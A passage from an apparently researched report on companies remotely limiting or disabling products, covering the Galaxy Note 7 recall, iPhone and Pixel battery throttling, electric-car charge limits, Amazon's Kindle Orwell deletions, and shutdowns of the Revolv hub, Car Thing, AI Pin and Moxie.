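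The CPSC's counts allow a rough estimate of how many overheating reports to expect during the delay. The September notice implies about 92 reports per million phones in less than four weeks of sales. In the next four weeks, there were 23 new reports from 1.9 million phones, or about 12 per million. At those rates, 133,000 unreturned phones would produce between one and seven reports in the 17 days from 19 December to 5 January. That estimate covers all US carriers, so Verizon's share would be smaller, and it assumes that every unreturned phone was in use and could charge fully. Nobody published how many of these owners had no other way to call for help, which we would need to know to compare the risk of the delay with the risk of disabling the phones sooner.

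A delay of 17 days seems defensible because so few fires were likely. An outright refusal would have been much harder to justify, because the danger would have continued indefinitely and owners who had ignored two recalls might have kept their phones for years.

Samsung could have met part of Verizon's objection by capping the battery at a low charge and allowing only emergency calls. The US update instead stopped the phone from charging at all, so eventually it couldn't call anyone, while in Canada a phone that had lost mobile service could still call 911. A low cap would have been only a compromise, because an emergency call needs a charged battery and the charged battery is the fire hazard.

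The dispute also made public how much Samsung depended on the carriers. Samsung had written the update and the CPSC had approved the recall programme, but each carrier decided when its customers would receive the update. MacRumors (2016) listed T-Mobile for 27 December, AT&T and Verizon for 5 January, and Sprint for 8 January. All four waited until after Christmas but stayed within the 30 days Samsung had allowed. Verizon drew the criticism, though it released the update on the same day as AT&T.

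Kaye later said that Samsung and the carriers had "fully delivered" on an agreement to carry out the recall. The agreement evidently didn't commit every carrier to the last step, disabling the phones, since Verizon publicly refused to do it. A vendor that needs other companies to deliver a disabling command should agree with them on the date and on how to handle emergency calls before it announces anything. Otherwise one company tells owners that their phone must stop working at once, while another tells them that disabling it is too dangerous.

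### The phones that stayed in use

Pressman (2017), *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won’t Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones*, reports that, according to Verizon, thousands of its customers were still using the Note 7 on 17 January 2017, twelve days after its date for the update. These customers, a tiny fraction of Verizon's 114 million subscribers, had avoided the update, but Verizon didn't say how.

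Verizon then announced that it would divert all outgoing calls from customers still using the Note 7 to customer service, except calls to 911. It also said it might bill them for the full price of the phone because they had already received refunds. Like a network block, the diversion didn't require the phone to install anything, but it had no effect on the battery.

Very little is known about these owners. Some may have liked the phone too much to return it, and others may have judged, correctly, that theirs would probably never catch fire. Kaye's return rate of 97 percent leaves about 57,000 phones in the United States. Worldwide, Samsung's *Our safety promise* reports 3 million sold and more than 96 percent returned by 23 January, which leaves fewer than 120,000. Many of those were probably broken, lost or lying in drawers. The formula for the residual fleet can't give a better figure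 because it needs the share of unreturned phones on which the update worked, and neither Samsung nor Verizon gave one.

### What was wrong with the batteries

Samsung presented its findings on 23 January 2017. About 700 engineers had tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries in a facility built to charge and discharge them automatically. They tried wired and wireless charging, and fast charging on and off. They removed the back cover from some phones to see whether the waterproof case was trapping heat. They also checked whether the iris scanner or particular apps drew too much current, and whether static electricity at the charging port could have caused the fires. None of these factors explained the fires, but repeated charging and discharging reproduced them in batteries from both suppliers.

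The battery has two long metal foils, one positive and one negative, with a thin insulating sheet called a separator between them. The manufacturer winds these layers into a roll and seals it in a soft pouch. If the foils touch, they cause an internal short circuit, in which current flows directly from one foil to the other and heats the battery from inside.

The two suppliers' batteries had different faults. Samsung SDI, the first supplier, had made the pouch too small, which bent the negative foil at one corner and strained the separator there. *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis* (White, 2017) reports that Exponent, an engineering firm Samsung hired to investigate, found this damage in every Samsung SDI battery it examined. Amperex Technology, the second supplier, had left sharp ridges of metal where it welded a connector to the positive foil. The foils swell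 and shrink as the battery charges and discharges, and this pushed the ridges towards the negative foil. Some of these batteries also lacked insulating tape over the connector.

Two other investigations support the diagnosis. Millennium Post's *Faulty battery caused Galaxy Note 7 fires* (2017) reported that South Korea's product safety agency also blamed the batteries and found no problem in the phone's hardware design or software. Loveridge and colleagues, at the University of Warwick, took a battery apart and found folded corners like those in the first supplier's batteries. They also found cracks in the coating of the negative foil at the folds and places where the separator's coating had come off. The CPSC was investigating too, but Kaye warned the public not to expect much. Samsung had put more people on this one problem than his whole agency employed. A regulator in that position has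 to rely heavily on the manufacturer's account of what went wrong and whether the remedy is safe.

Exponent found nothing wrong when it first examined the second supplier's batteries. The second fault, a welding defect, appeared only in batteries made after that examination. MPR News' *Samsung pins blame on batteries for Galaxy Note 7 fires* (2017) attributes the problems partly to the rush to replace the first phones. The decision to offer a new Note 7 therefore rested on evidence from batteries made before the rush, while many owners received batteries made during it.

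A refund or a different model would have avoided this risk. By October the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, reported that Samsung itself recommended a refund. In early September, a refund would have looked like an expensive overreaction, because Samsung believed it had found the cause and it had a second supplier ready. But a vendor that offers the same product again should first test units from the enlarged production run, and keep testing as the run continues.

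### What a charging limit does to a faulty battery

A battery limited to 60 percent charge can still short-circuit, because the limit doesn't straighten a bent foil or remove a ridge of metal. Short circuits may be a little less frequent, since the foils should swell less when the battery never fills up, but the owner also has to charge it more often.

The larger effect is on what happens after the short circuit. According to Loveridge and colleagues, the short circuit heats one spot inside the battery, and at about 100°C a protective film on the electrodes starts to break down, which releases more heat. The extra heat sets off further reactions, some of which produce flammable gases, and the charged material on the positive foil can give off oxygen. If nothing interrupts these reactions, their heat keeps driving them until the battery burns, a process engineers call thermal runaway.

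According to White's slides, heating from a short circuit leads to thermal runaway "at high states of charge", and Humrick reports that a high charge increased the danger in both suppliers' batteries. A battery at 60 percent holds roughly 40 percent less electrical energy than a full one, so a short circuit can release less. There is good reason to think the limit made the phones safer, but how much safer is unclear. Neither White nor Humrick says how much charge counts as high, so a phone at 60 percent may have been well below the danger point or only slightly below it.

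By the same reasoning, the last US update gave the best protection because it let the battery drain and stay drained, whereas the network blocks did not affect the battery.

No published figures show that the limits prevented fires. Showing this would require counts of fires in phones with the limit and in similar phones without it, but the CPSC's last count dates from 13 October, before the US limit began. Even good counts might not have shown whether the limit worked. At the rates implied by the two recall notices, the 285,000 US phones not yet returned in early November would have produced between 3 and 26 reports of overheating in four weeks without any limit. If the limit had halved that number, there would have been 2 to 13 fewer reports, but the number of phones was falling quickly anyway and some owners had switched theirs off. The case for the limit therefore rests on how batteries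 fail, and on the limit being less disruptive to owners than disabling the phone.

Maluf thought factory tests would never catch every rare defect, and argued that phones should monitor their own batteries and shut down when they detect a dangerous condition developing. If software could do that reliably, a vendor could disable only the one phone in 20,000 that was about to fail.

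## Limiting batteries that stay in use: iPhones, Pixels and electric cars

Samsung limited the Note 7's battery while trying to get every phone back, but Apple, Google and two carmakers have limited products they expected owners to keep, sometimes for years. Because those owners have to live with the limit, they care how much it takes away, whether anyone told them, and what would lift it.

### Why an old battery turns a phone off

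Every battery has some internal resistance, which uses up part of its voltage whenever current flows. The phone gets what is left:

voltage at the phone = battery's voltage at rest − current × internal resistance

Suppose a partly drained battery has 3.7 volts at rest, and the phone switches off if it gets less than 3.3. When the processor works hard, the phone draws 3 amperes. A new battery with a resistance of 0.05 ohms loses 0.15 volts, so the phone gets 3.55 and keeps running. After a few years the resistance might be 0.15 ohms. The battery then loses 0.45 volts under the same load, so the phone gets 3.25 and shuts down with plenty of charge left. Cold weather also raises the resistance.

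The vendor can prevent this by slowing the processor. If the phone never draws more than 2 amperes, the old battery loses only 0.3 volts and the phone gets 3.4 volts. Limiting how far the battery charges would make the shutdowns worse, because the battery would spend more time at low voltage.

Reducing fire risk instead requires a limit on how fully the battery charges, like the Note 7's. The vendor can impose this limit by lowering the battery's maximum voltage. Slower charging can also help, because charging an old battery too fast may deposit metallic lithium on the negative electrode and eventually cause a short circuit.

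### The iPhone slowdown

*iPhone Performances and their Batteries* (Poole, 2018) reports that in December 2016 some iPhone 6s phones were shutting down with 30 percent of their charge left. Apple released a fix the next month in a software update, iOS 10.2.1. The update checked the phone's temperature, its remaining charge and the battery's impedance (roughly, its resistance), and limited the processor's top speed if these suggested that a shutdown was likely (MacRumors, *What to Know About Apple Slowing Down iPhones to Prevent Unexpected Shutdowns*, 2018). Apple did not tell owners that the update might slow their phones. 9to5Mac reported that, according to Apple, the update had reduced shutdowns by 80 percent on the iPhone 6s and 70 percent on the iPhone 6.

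John Poole runs the company behind Geekbench, a program that measures a device's computing speed and uploads the score to a public database. His users began complaining about slow iPhones in September 2017, but he couldn't reproduce the problem. In December, an iPhone owner reported on Reddit that a new battery had made the phone fast again. Poole then plotted about 120,000 scores from the iPhone 6s and iPhone 7, separating them by iOS version.

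On iOS 10.2.0, the iPhone 6s scores formed a single peak around the average. On 10.2.1, four smaller peaks also appeared at lower scores. Poole argued in Geekbench (2017) that the change was too abrupt for ageing batteries alone to explain, and that Apple had probably begun limiting performance once a battery deteriorated past a certain point. The iPhone 7 scores looked the same on every version until 11.2.0, when they began to resemble those of the 6s. The data can't show what share of iPhones Apple had slowed, because people who run speed tests are not a random sample and owners of slow phones may be more likely to run one. But they are strong evidence that the software was responsible.

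The effect on an individual phone could be large. The repair company iFixit informally tested four iPhones that were two to three years old and found scores as low as 40 percent of the published figure.

Apple confirmed the slowdown on 20 December 2017. Its statement, quoted in *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone* (Gray, 2017), explained that cold, old or nearly empty batteries are less able to supply peak current. The engineering was reasonable, and many owners would probably have preferred a slow phone to one that shut down without warning. Poole objected that owners didn't know they had a battery problem. Someone with a slow phone would conclude that they needed a new one, when a new battery would have fixed it.

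Eight days later, Apple apologised in *A Message to Our Customers about iPhone Batteries and Performance* (2017) and denied ever degrading a product to make customers upgrade. It cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29 until the end of 2018 and promised to show users the condition of their battery. iOS 11.3 added this display and restored affected phones to full speed. iMore's *How to use Battery Health in iOS 11.3* reported that the slowdown would return only after another unexpected shutdown. Owners could then turn it off, according to MacRumors' *How to Disable Apple's Performance Management Features in Older iPhones*.

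DW's *Apple fined €25 million for slowing iPhone software* (2020) reported that in February 2020 Apple agreed to pay €25 million in France for failing to tell owners that the updates could slow their phones. The French association Halt Planned Obsolescence had filed the complaint. JURIST's *France fines Apple €25 million for slowing old iPhones without warning* (2020) noted that owners who had installed the updates couldn't go back to an earlier version.

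In November 2020, Apple agreed to pay $113 million to 34 US states, including $24.6 million to California. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (2020) described the case as one of misrepresentation. The states alleged that Apple had hidden the battery problem instead of disclosing it or replacing the batteries, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *State of Alaska Announces $113 Million Settlement with Apple Over iPhone Throttling* (2020). Apple admitted no wrongdoing, Fortune (2020) reported. iPhone owners had brought a separate class action, which Apple settled the same year for $310 million to $500 million, depending on how many people claimed.

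### Google's battery updates

Google released the Pixel 4a in August 2020 and had stopped supporting it by January 2025, so owners were surprised when the company announced an automatic update that would arrive from 8 January. Google's *Pixel 4a Battery Performance Program* (2025) stated that some phones needed the update "to improve the stability of their battery's performance" and would afterwards hold less charge and charge differently, but it did not mention overheating.

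Android Authority's *There is even more to the Google Pixel 4a's horrific battery update* (2025) calculated the lost battery capacity from Google's published code. Lishen and Amperex had both made battery cells for the phone, and the update limited only Lishen's. It lowered their maximum voltage from 4.45 to 3.95 volts. The phone can't use the battery below 3.3 volts, so this 11 percent cut shrank the usable range from 1.15 volts to 0.65. Voltage doesn't fall evenly as a battery drains, so the article used the phone's original charging curve, on which 3.95 volts corresponded to 56 percent of a full charge. Owners therefore lost about 44 percent of their capacity. The update also halved the maximum charging current.

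The limit was slightly stricter than the 60 percent Samsung had imposed on the Note 7. Google had marked the update as an emergency release, which can skip some of the usual certification steps. Android Authority inferred that the company was probably dealing with a safety problem.

Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, was the first to make the danger public, in March 2025, according to Android Authority's *Google wants you to forget about its Pixel battery issues* (2025). The ACCC lists the update as a recall, gives overheating as the reason and warns of fire and burns. By then, some owners had spent two months trying to get around the update. Android Authority reported that they were blocking their phones' network requests or installing LineageOS, an alternative operating system, to get their battery life back. Google's vague wording made the update less effective as a safety measure,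 because those with Lishen cells were removing a fire precaution that they thought was only an inconvenience.

Google was more open about the Pixel 6a. Its *Pixel 6a Battery Performance Program* (2025) called the update mandatory, gave overheating as the reason and set 8 July 2025 as the start date. Every Pixel 6a received the software, but it limits only certain phones, and only after 400 charge cycles. A cycle is one full battery's worth of use, whether in one day or over several. 9to5Google's *Google removes Pixel 6a factory images prior to mandatory battery update* put 400 cycles at about two years of normal use. The phone warns its owner at 375 cycles.

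Google did not state how much capacity the Pixel 6a would lose. Notebookcheck reported complaints on Reddit and Google's support forum that battery life had fallen by more than half. Those are probably among the worst cases, since people whose phones still last all day have little reason to post.

There was more evidence that the Pixel 6a was dangerous. At least five owners had reported fires by August 2025, and the ACCC refers to incidents that caused serious burns. According to 9to5Google's *You should really get your Pixel 6a battery replaced*, the last of the five phones already had the update when it caught fire while charging overnight. Its owner told Android Authority that no shop in their country offered the free battery replacement. This fire shows why a vendor should offer a new battery as well as a limit. It doesn't show that the limit is useless, since a limit can only lower the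 risk, and the update doesn't limit a phone until its battery reaches 400 charge cycles.

#### Refusing the limit

The updates installed themselves and restarted the phone. Google also removed the older system software for both models from its website. Android Authority reported that Google had hosted almost three years of versions for the Pixel 4a, and owners had been using them to undo the update. In May 2025, a separate update raised the rollback number on the Pixel 6a and five other models, so that they would no longer start older versions of Android 15, as Google warned at the time. This blocked one way of avoiding the battery limit, but that probably wasn't its purpose, since Google presented the change as protection against security flaws and five of the six models weren't part of the battery programme.

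The official way to lift the limit on the Pixel 6a is to replace the battery, and the phone then turns the limit off. That seems right for a safety measure, because replacing the battery removes the hazard as well as the restriction.

#### What Google offered

Owners of affected phones could choose a free replacement battery, cash or store credit. For the Pixel 4a, the offer was $50 in cash or $100 in credit. TechRadar's *Got a Pixel 6a?* listed $100 in cash or $150 in credit for the Pixel 6a. Owners who took cash or credit could keep using the phone.

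A technician inspected the phone before fitting the free battery, and owners might have to pay for other damage. Android Authority warned that a Pixel 4a owner could be quoted $270 plus tax for a refurbished phone. Businesses that had bought Pixel 6a phones for their staff got no free battery or payment, although their phones received the same limit.

Both offers ended in 2026, on 8 January for the Pixel 4a and 8 July for the Pixel 6a. The Pixel 6a's limit is triggered at 400 cycles, and Google advised owners who wanted a free battery to wait until their phone reached that count. But shops were selling the Pixel 6a until at least March 2024, and someone who bought one then and used it lightly may not reach 400 cycles until after the deadline. They will then get the limit without the free battery. A vendor that delays a limit should let each owner claim the remedy for some time after the limit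 takes effect.

#### What the regulators did

Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards also treated the updates as a response to a fire hazard. Its *Product Safety Report* (November 2025) on the Pixel 4a concluded that the phone did not meet British safety regulations for electrical equipment. The Office rated the risk as low for the Pixel 4a and, in a separate report, as medium for the Pixel 6a. Both reports accept the remote update as the corrective action.

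The two regulators therefore let owners keep phones with faulty batteries, as long as software limited the batteries. The ACCC cites Google for the claim that the update reduces the danger, and neither regulator published a test of its own. Like the CPSC with the Note 7, they seem to have relied on the manufacturer to judge whether its remedy worked.

### Charge limits in cars

A limit on a car battery reduces how far the owner can drive on a charge. In November 2020, General Motors (GM) recalled about 69,000 Chevrolet Bolts from the 2017 to 2019 model years after five fires. While GM's engineers looked for the cause, dealers installed software that limited the battery to 90 percent of a full charge. Owners had to bring the car in for the software and could decline to, so the limit wasn't remote.

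In the spring of 2021, GM offered new software to look for faulty batteries and restore the full charge. Two cars caught fire after receiving that repair. GM asked owners to go back to the 90 percent limit, park outside after charging and avoid running the battery low. It traced the fires to two manufacturing defects that could occur in the same cell, a torn tab on the negative electrode and a folded separator. In August it extended the recall to every Bolt, about 142,000 cars.

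GM replaced the batteries in the older cars. For most cars from 2020 to 2022, it eventually chose software that limits the charge to 80 percent for about 6,200 miles while checking the battery, then lifts the limit if it finds nothing wrong. For a rare defect, this is a better design than permanently limiting every car, but it depends on the software detecting the defect, which the 2021 version had failed to do.

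In May 2019, after parked Model S cars had burned in Shanghai and Hong Kong, Tesla remotely changed the charging and cooling settings of the Model S and Model X. It said publicly that it was acting out of caution and to make batteries last longer, but some owners found out only when their cars showed less range. One of them sued that August. According to the settlement papers, Tesla had lowered the maximum voltage of 1,743 Model S cars by about 10 percent for three months and by about 7 percent for another seven. An update in March 2020 began restoring it. By the time of the settlement in July 2021, 1,552 cars had their full voltage back and 57 had new batteries. Tesla paid $1.5 million, including $625 to each owner.

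### Whether secrecy cost more than the limit

| Product | What owners learned | How they could avoid or lift the limit | What they were offered or won | Evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, 2017 | Nothing for 11 months | New battery, and later a setting | $50 off a battery, then a class-action payment | Unexpected shutdowns, no fires |
| Pixel 4a, 2025 | The limit, but not the overheating | Other software, or possibly a new battery | Free battery, $50 or $100 in credit | Overheating, which Britain rated a low risk |
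| Pixel 6a, 2025 | The limit and the overheating | New battery | Free battery, $100 or $150 in credit | At least five reported fires, some serious burns |
| Chevrolet Bolt, 2020 | The limit and the fires | Staying away from the dealer, or completing the repair | New battery or new software, then a class-action payment | Five fires before the first recall |
| Tesla Model S, 2019 | New settings, but not the lost range | Waiting for Tesla to lift it | $625 | Fires in Shanghai and Hong Kong |

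Apple paid by far the most, although its limit was the only one unrelated to fire. The public cases against Apple support the common conclusion that secrecy cost it more than the slowdown itself. France penalised the failure to inform owners, and the US states alleged concealment. Apple also kept slowing phones after iOS 11.3, once it had told owners, and the later penalties concerned the earlier period. However, iOS 11.3 also let owners turn the slowdown off, so either the information or the new setting could have satisfied them. Italy's competition authority, which fined Apple €10 million in 2018, had objected both to the missing information and to owners having no way to reverse the change.

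Apple's payments were large partly because it had sold many millions of the affected phones. Tesla's settlement covered fewer than 2,000 cars, but it paid far more per car than the $25 per phone that Apple's class-action settlement first offered, even though the cars recovered most of their range.

The Bolt is the best counterexample. GM announced its limit, explained the danger and replaced many of the batteries, yet in 2024 it and LG, which had made the cells, agreed to pay $150 million to settle a class action. Bolt owners complained that they had paid for a car with a certain range and a safe battery and had received neither, a complaint that disclosure after the sale doesn't resolve.

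Google told Pixel 4a owners about the limit but not about the hazard, and the Australian and British regulators responded with safety notices rather than fines. Apple had hidden the limit, so owners couldn't tell why their phones were slow. Regulators may find a hidden limit easier to prosecute because its effect on what people buy is easier to show. But hiding the hazard can do more harm, because an owner who doesn't know about it has every reason to remove the limit that protects against it.

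Google now builds a battery limit into new phones before it sells them. Google's *Understand your Pixel battery* describes a feature that lowers the battery's maximum voltage in stages between 200 and 1,000 charge cycles. Owners can turn it off on older models, from the Pixel 6a to the Pixel 9 Pro Fold, but not on the Pixel 9a and later models. Buyers can find out about the limit before they pay, but they can't easily judge how much it will affect them, because Google mentions only "small decreases" in how long the battery lasts and gives no figure.

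## Taking back content or service: Kindle books and the Revolv hub

Some companies have gone further than limiting a product's battery. In July 2009, Amazon took back whole Kindle books that its customers had paid for, and in 2016 Nest ended the service that made the Revolv home hub work. Amazon had sold the books without the right to do so, and Nest wanted its engineers to work on other products, so neither company was responding to a hazard.

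### The Orwell deletions

In mid-July 2009, Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from some customers' Kindle e-readers (Stone, 2009, New York Times). *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle* (Italie, 2009) reported that a third party had added the books to the Kindle store through Amazon's self-service platform without owning the rights. When the rights holder complained, Amazon removed the books from its store and from customers' Kindles and refunded the price. eWeek's *Amazon CEO Bezos Apologizes for Orwell Deletion from Kindle* reported that the refund emails arrived around the same time as the deletions, so customers had no chance to object.

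Amazon deleted the books through the Kindle's ordinary synchronisation. In 2009, a Kindle connected to Amazon over a mobile network and matched its library to the customer's account. This let customers who replaced a lost Kindle download all their books to the new one. But when Amazon removed a book from an account, the Kindle deleted its copy the next time it connected. A Kindle with its wireless connection switched off would have kept the book, but its owner would have needed to know about the deletion in advance.

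Amazon had to stop selling the pirated books, but it is less clear that it had to take back the copies it had already sold. CBC News (2009) quoted a customer who had paid 99 cents for *1984*, so Amazon could probably have settled with the rights holder for a modest sum and let customers keep their copies. It could also have replaced the pirated *1984* with an authorised edition, which was available for the Kindle by 19 July.

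A refund of 99 cents didn't cover everything customers lost. Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old student in Michigan, was reading *1984* for a class and had taken notes on his Kindle. CBS News' *Amazon Agrees To Kindle Suit Settlement* reported his complaint that the deletion had made his notes useless. The notes survived, but the passages they referred to had been deleted.

Amazon promised within days to change its systems so that it would not remove books "in these circumstances". AP (2009) reported that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, apologised to customers about a week after the deletions. He called the company's solution "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles".

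Amazon's apology didn't settle whether it had the right to delete the books. InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000* noted that under the Kindle agreement, Amazon licensed books to customers instead of selling them and claimed a right to change the service. But lawyers had argued that the agreement didn't clearly let Amazon delete a book after a customer had paid for it.

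No court decided the question. Gawronski and another customer, Antoine Bruguier, sued, and Amazon settled in September. TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009) published the main terms. Amazon promised not to remotely delete or modify works on Kindles that customers had bought and were using in the United States, unless:

- the customer consents
- the customer asks for a refund or doesn't pay, for example because a card issuer refuses the payment
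- a court or regulator orders it
- the change is reasonably necessary to protect the customer, the device or its network, for example by removing malicious code

Under these terms, Amazon would need an order from a court or regulator, not just a publisher's complaint, before it could repeat the Orwell deletions against its customers' wishes. The exception for protecting customers and networks is looser, because Amazon decides whether a deletion is necessary and a customer could challenge the decision only afterwards. The promise also doesn't cover other companies' applications, according to FindLaw, or Kindles used outside the United States.

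The $150,000 was a fee for the customers' lawyers, and the lead firm gave its share to charity. Customers could get the book back or take $30, about thirty times what some had paid. According to court papers quoted in eWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Suit, but Will Other Issues Follow?*, those who chose the book would automatically get their notes back too.

The settlement also doesn't oblige Amazon to help customers keep their own copies. Customers could once download a purchased book to a computer and copy it to a Kindle by USB cable, but Amazon withdrew that option in February 2025. Files saved before then stay on the computer whatever happens to the customer's account, but most books bought since exist only on devices and apps that synchronise with Amazon.

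### Why the Revolv hub stopped working

Revolv's home hub cost $299 and contained radio transmitters for several brands of light bulbs, locks, thermostats and sound systems. Owners controlled these devices from a phone app and could set lights to come on at a certain time or when someone arrived home. Business Insider's *The smart-home device that Google is deliberately disabling* reported that the hub's advertising had promised a "lifetime subscription".

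Nest acquired Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub, but kept its online service running. In late February 2016, Nest announced on Revolv's website and in the app that the hub and app would stop working on 15 May. In the announcement, which The Next Web reprinted, the company said it was putting all its energy into Nest's own platform and could no longer allocate resources to Revolv. It also told owners that the one-year warranty had expired on every hub.

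The Revolv hub's radios still worked, but Revolv had built the hub and its app to rely on its cloud service, meaning programs running on the company's own servers, and neither worked without it. A hub can switch on a lamp in the same home without a distant server, and Corbet (2016), in *The Internet of bricks*, argued that Revolv's hub should have been able to do its basic work with no internet connection. He thought only control from outside the home might be difficult without a server.

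Owners couldn't fix this by installing different software, because the hub was locked. It wouldn't run a changed copy of its own software, even though much of that software was free for anyone to copy and change. Corbet inferred from Revolv's licence page that the hub ran a version of Linux, a free operating system. A lock like this protects a device against malicious software, but it also prevents anyone from getting the device working again after the vendor stops supporting it.

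Accounts differ on whether Nest also sent the hubs a command. *Your hub should be local and open* (2016), from the open-source home automation project Home Assistant, claimed that an update would disable each hub. FTC staff described Nest as shutting down the services the hub needed, and they were better placed to know because they had confidential information from the company. The difference affects how people can save such a device, because a disabling update may have to be undone on every hub before a substitute server can help.

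The announcement drew little attention until 4 April, when Arlo Gilbert attacked it in an online essay. Gilbert ran a medical app company and used a Revolv to control his lights and music. Pressman (2016) reported in *Nest's Meager Response To Revolv Users Falls Short* that, two days later, Nest pointed out that it had given 75 days' notice and offered to consider compensation "on a case-by-case basis".

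Within a couple of weeks, Nest was offering full refunds. Perzanowski, in *FTC's Revolv investigation* (2016), guessed that the agency's investigation had a lot to do with this. That seems likely, but Fortune corrected Pressman's article to add that Nest had been contacting customers and paying some compensation since February. The investigation and the bad publicity may therefore have led Nest to expand an existing offer.

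### What the FTC objected to

US law prohibits unfair business practices, meaning those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In July 2016, FTC staff wrote to Nest that reasonable consumers would not have expected the company to make their hubs unusable. They were concerned that disabling the hubs would cause substantial, unjustified injury that owners couldn't reasonably avoid (FTC, 2016).

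The staff compared the case with Orkin, a pest control company that had guaranteed customers lifetime protection for a fixed annual fee and later raised the fee. The FTC found the increase unfair in 1986, and an appeals court upheld the decision. In both cases, a company unilaterally changed the terms after customers had relied on them. The comparison fits Revolv well because of the "lifetime subscription", but it would be weaker for a company that had promised nothing about how long its product would last.

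The staff closed the investigation without recommending action. Their main reasons were that Revolv had sold few hubs, that Nest had been paying full refunds since announcing the shutdown, and that it had told customers about the refunds on the website, in the app and by email. They also wrote that closing the case didn't mean Nest had obeyed the law.

A vendor planning a shutdown should be careful about relying on this letter. It suggests that a full refund helps a vendor's case considerably, but it doesn't guarantee the same treatment for a company with a million customers, and no court reviewed the reasoning. A refund also doesn't compensate an owner for the time spent connecting a dozen lights and locks. The letter gives the shutdown date as 19 June, five weeks later than Nest had announced, which gave owners more time to find a replacement.

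In a blog post that accompanied the letter, the FTC (2016) asked companies to consider whether they were selling a device, a service or both, and whether buyers would expect the device to have an "expiration date", which are both questions to answer at the time of sale.

### Car Thing, the AI Pin and Moxie

Spotify's Car Thing was a $90 screen that let drivers control the music service on their phones. Spotify released it to the general public in February 2022 and announced that July that it would stop making it. In May 2024, owners learned that the device would stop working on 9 December, less than three years after its general launch. SlashGear's *Spotify Is Killing Car Thing* (2024) reported that Spotify offered no trade-in or recycling programme and advised owners to take the device to a local recycling facility.

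Spotify changed its mind about refunds within days. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify hit with class action lawsuit over discontinued ‘Car Thing’ device* reported that owners sued on 28 May, alleging that Spotify had sold a product it knew would become obsolete. They had dropped the case by July. Complete Music Update's *One Liners* (2024) reported that Spotify had begun refunding customers in late May, but only those who had bought the device directly from it. Someone who had bought the same device elsewhere therefore could not get the $90 refund.

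Some owners asked Spotify to release the Car Thing's software so that others could adapt it. The company had already published some of the important parts. Android Authority's *Turns out Spotify can't open-source Car Thing because it's a potato* (2024) reported that anyone could download the code for the bootloader and the core of the operating system, and that the chip allowed owners to install their own software. But the article described the hardware as almost pointless to adapt because it had only 512 megabytes of memory.

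That verdict was too pessimistic, because Car Thing had enough memory for its original job. By August 2026, outside developers had released Mira, free software that restores much of what the device did, including its knob, preset buttons, album art and basic voice control, according to Android Authority's *Bring your old Spotify Car Thing back to life* (2026). But Mira still needs a Spotify account, and Spotify hasn't endorsed it, so the company could probably break it by changing its service.

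Humane's AI Pin was a small computer that people wore on their clothes and spoke to. It cost $699 and required a $24 monthly subscription, so a customer who bought one at its launch in April 2024 had spent about $940 by February 2025. That month, Humane announced that it was selling its software and patents to HP for $116 million and would turn off the pins' servers in ten days. Gruber (2025) quoted Humane's assurance that offline features "like battery level" would still work, but remarked that the pin would then do nothing useful.

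Only customers whose pins had shipped on or after 15 November 2024 could get a refund, and they had to apply by 27 February. The next day, Humane would turn off the servers and delete all customer data. It encouraged people to download their data first (Nolan, 2025), but anyone who didn't see the announcement within ten days would lose their data along with the device.

Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* (2025) estimated that refunding every buyer would have cost $5.6 million, assuming 8,000 pins. That is less than five percent of what HP paid. The article explained that a company that buys another generally takes on its obligations, while one that buys only its assets can often avoid them. There are exceptions, such as when the deal amounts to a merger, and Consumer Reports argued that one might apply to HP because it took the pin's operating system and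 Humane's leadership and left almost nothing behind. Still, the sale's structure made it harder for pin owners to claim anything from HP.

*Flopped Humane "AI Pin" Gets An Experimental SDK* (Hackaday, June 2025) described PenumbraOS, an experimental system from outside developers that lets other people's programs use functions Humane had locked on the pin. It is mainly useful to programmers, and most people who wore a pin to make calls or ask questions still have a device that can do neither.

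Moxie was a $799 talking robot for children, particularly those who needed help with social and emotional skills. In December 2024, its maker, Embodied, announced that an investor had withdrawn and the company was closing. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the robots would probably stop working within days and that there was no money for refunds. Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* reported that orders from the previous 30 days might still be refunded. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children.

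Embodied told parents in its *Closing FAQs* that Moxie relied on cloud services that nobody could replicate locally. A group of its former technical staff then replicated some of them with OpenMoxie, a program that runs on the family's own computer in place of Embodied's servers. *What Happens When Robots Die?* reported that OpenMoxie brought back features such as daily missions and reading activities.

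Families could use OpenMoxie only if their robot had installed an update that Embodied's servers would deliver until 30 January 2025 at the latest. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* also warned that the company had no support staff to help install the update. A Moxie left switched off for those weeks missed the update and could not get it later, because the servers had shut down.

| Product | Notice | Refund | What worked afterwards |
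|---|---|---|---|
| Revolv hub, 2016 | 75 days, and five more weeks in the end | Full price | Nothing |
| Car Thing, 2024 | 200 days | Full price, if bought from Spotify | Many functions, with outside developers' software |
| AI Pin, 2025 | 10 days | Full price, for recent purchases only | Battery level and little else |
| Moxie, 2025 | About seven weeks, though Embodied first expected days | None, except perhaps for the latest orders | Some activities, with a local server and a timely update |

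Refunds depended largely on whether the company still had money. Nest and Spotify could afford them and paid once people complained. Embodied had no money, so a legal right to a refund would have done little for the parents who bought its robots. Whether customers could keep using a device depended on whether anyone could replace its software or its server. Embodied left its customers with a better way to keep using the product than Nest did, although Nest belonged to one of the richest companies in the world.

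### What buyers can find out beforehand

In the 2024 survey, FTC staff tested how easily a shopper could learn how long a product would receive software support. They chose 184 products in 64 categories, mostly from lists of well-reviewed devices, and left out cars, computers and tablets. They spent up to three minutes on each product's web page and another three on a Google search.

Of the 163 products whose pages gave no support period, 43 had one that could be found through Google. In 30 of those cases it was on the manufacturer's own website, often in the help pages. For the other 120 products, or 65 percent of the total, neither the product pages nor Google provided a support period.

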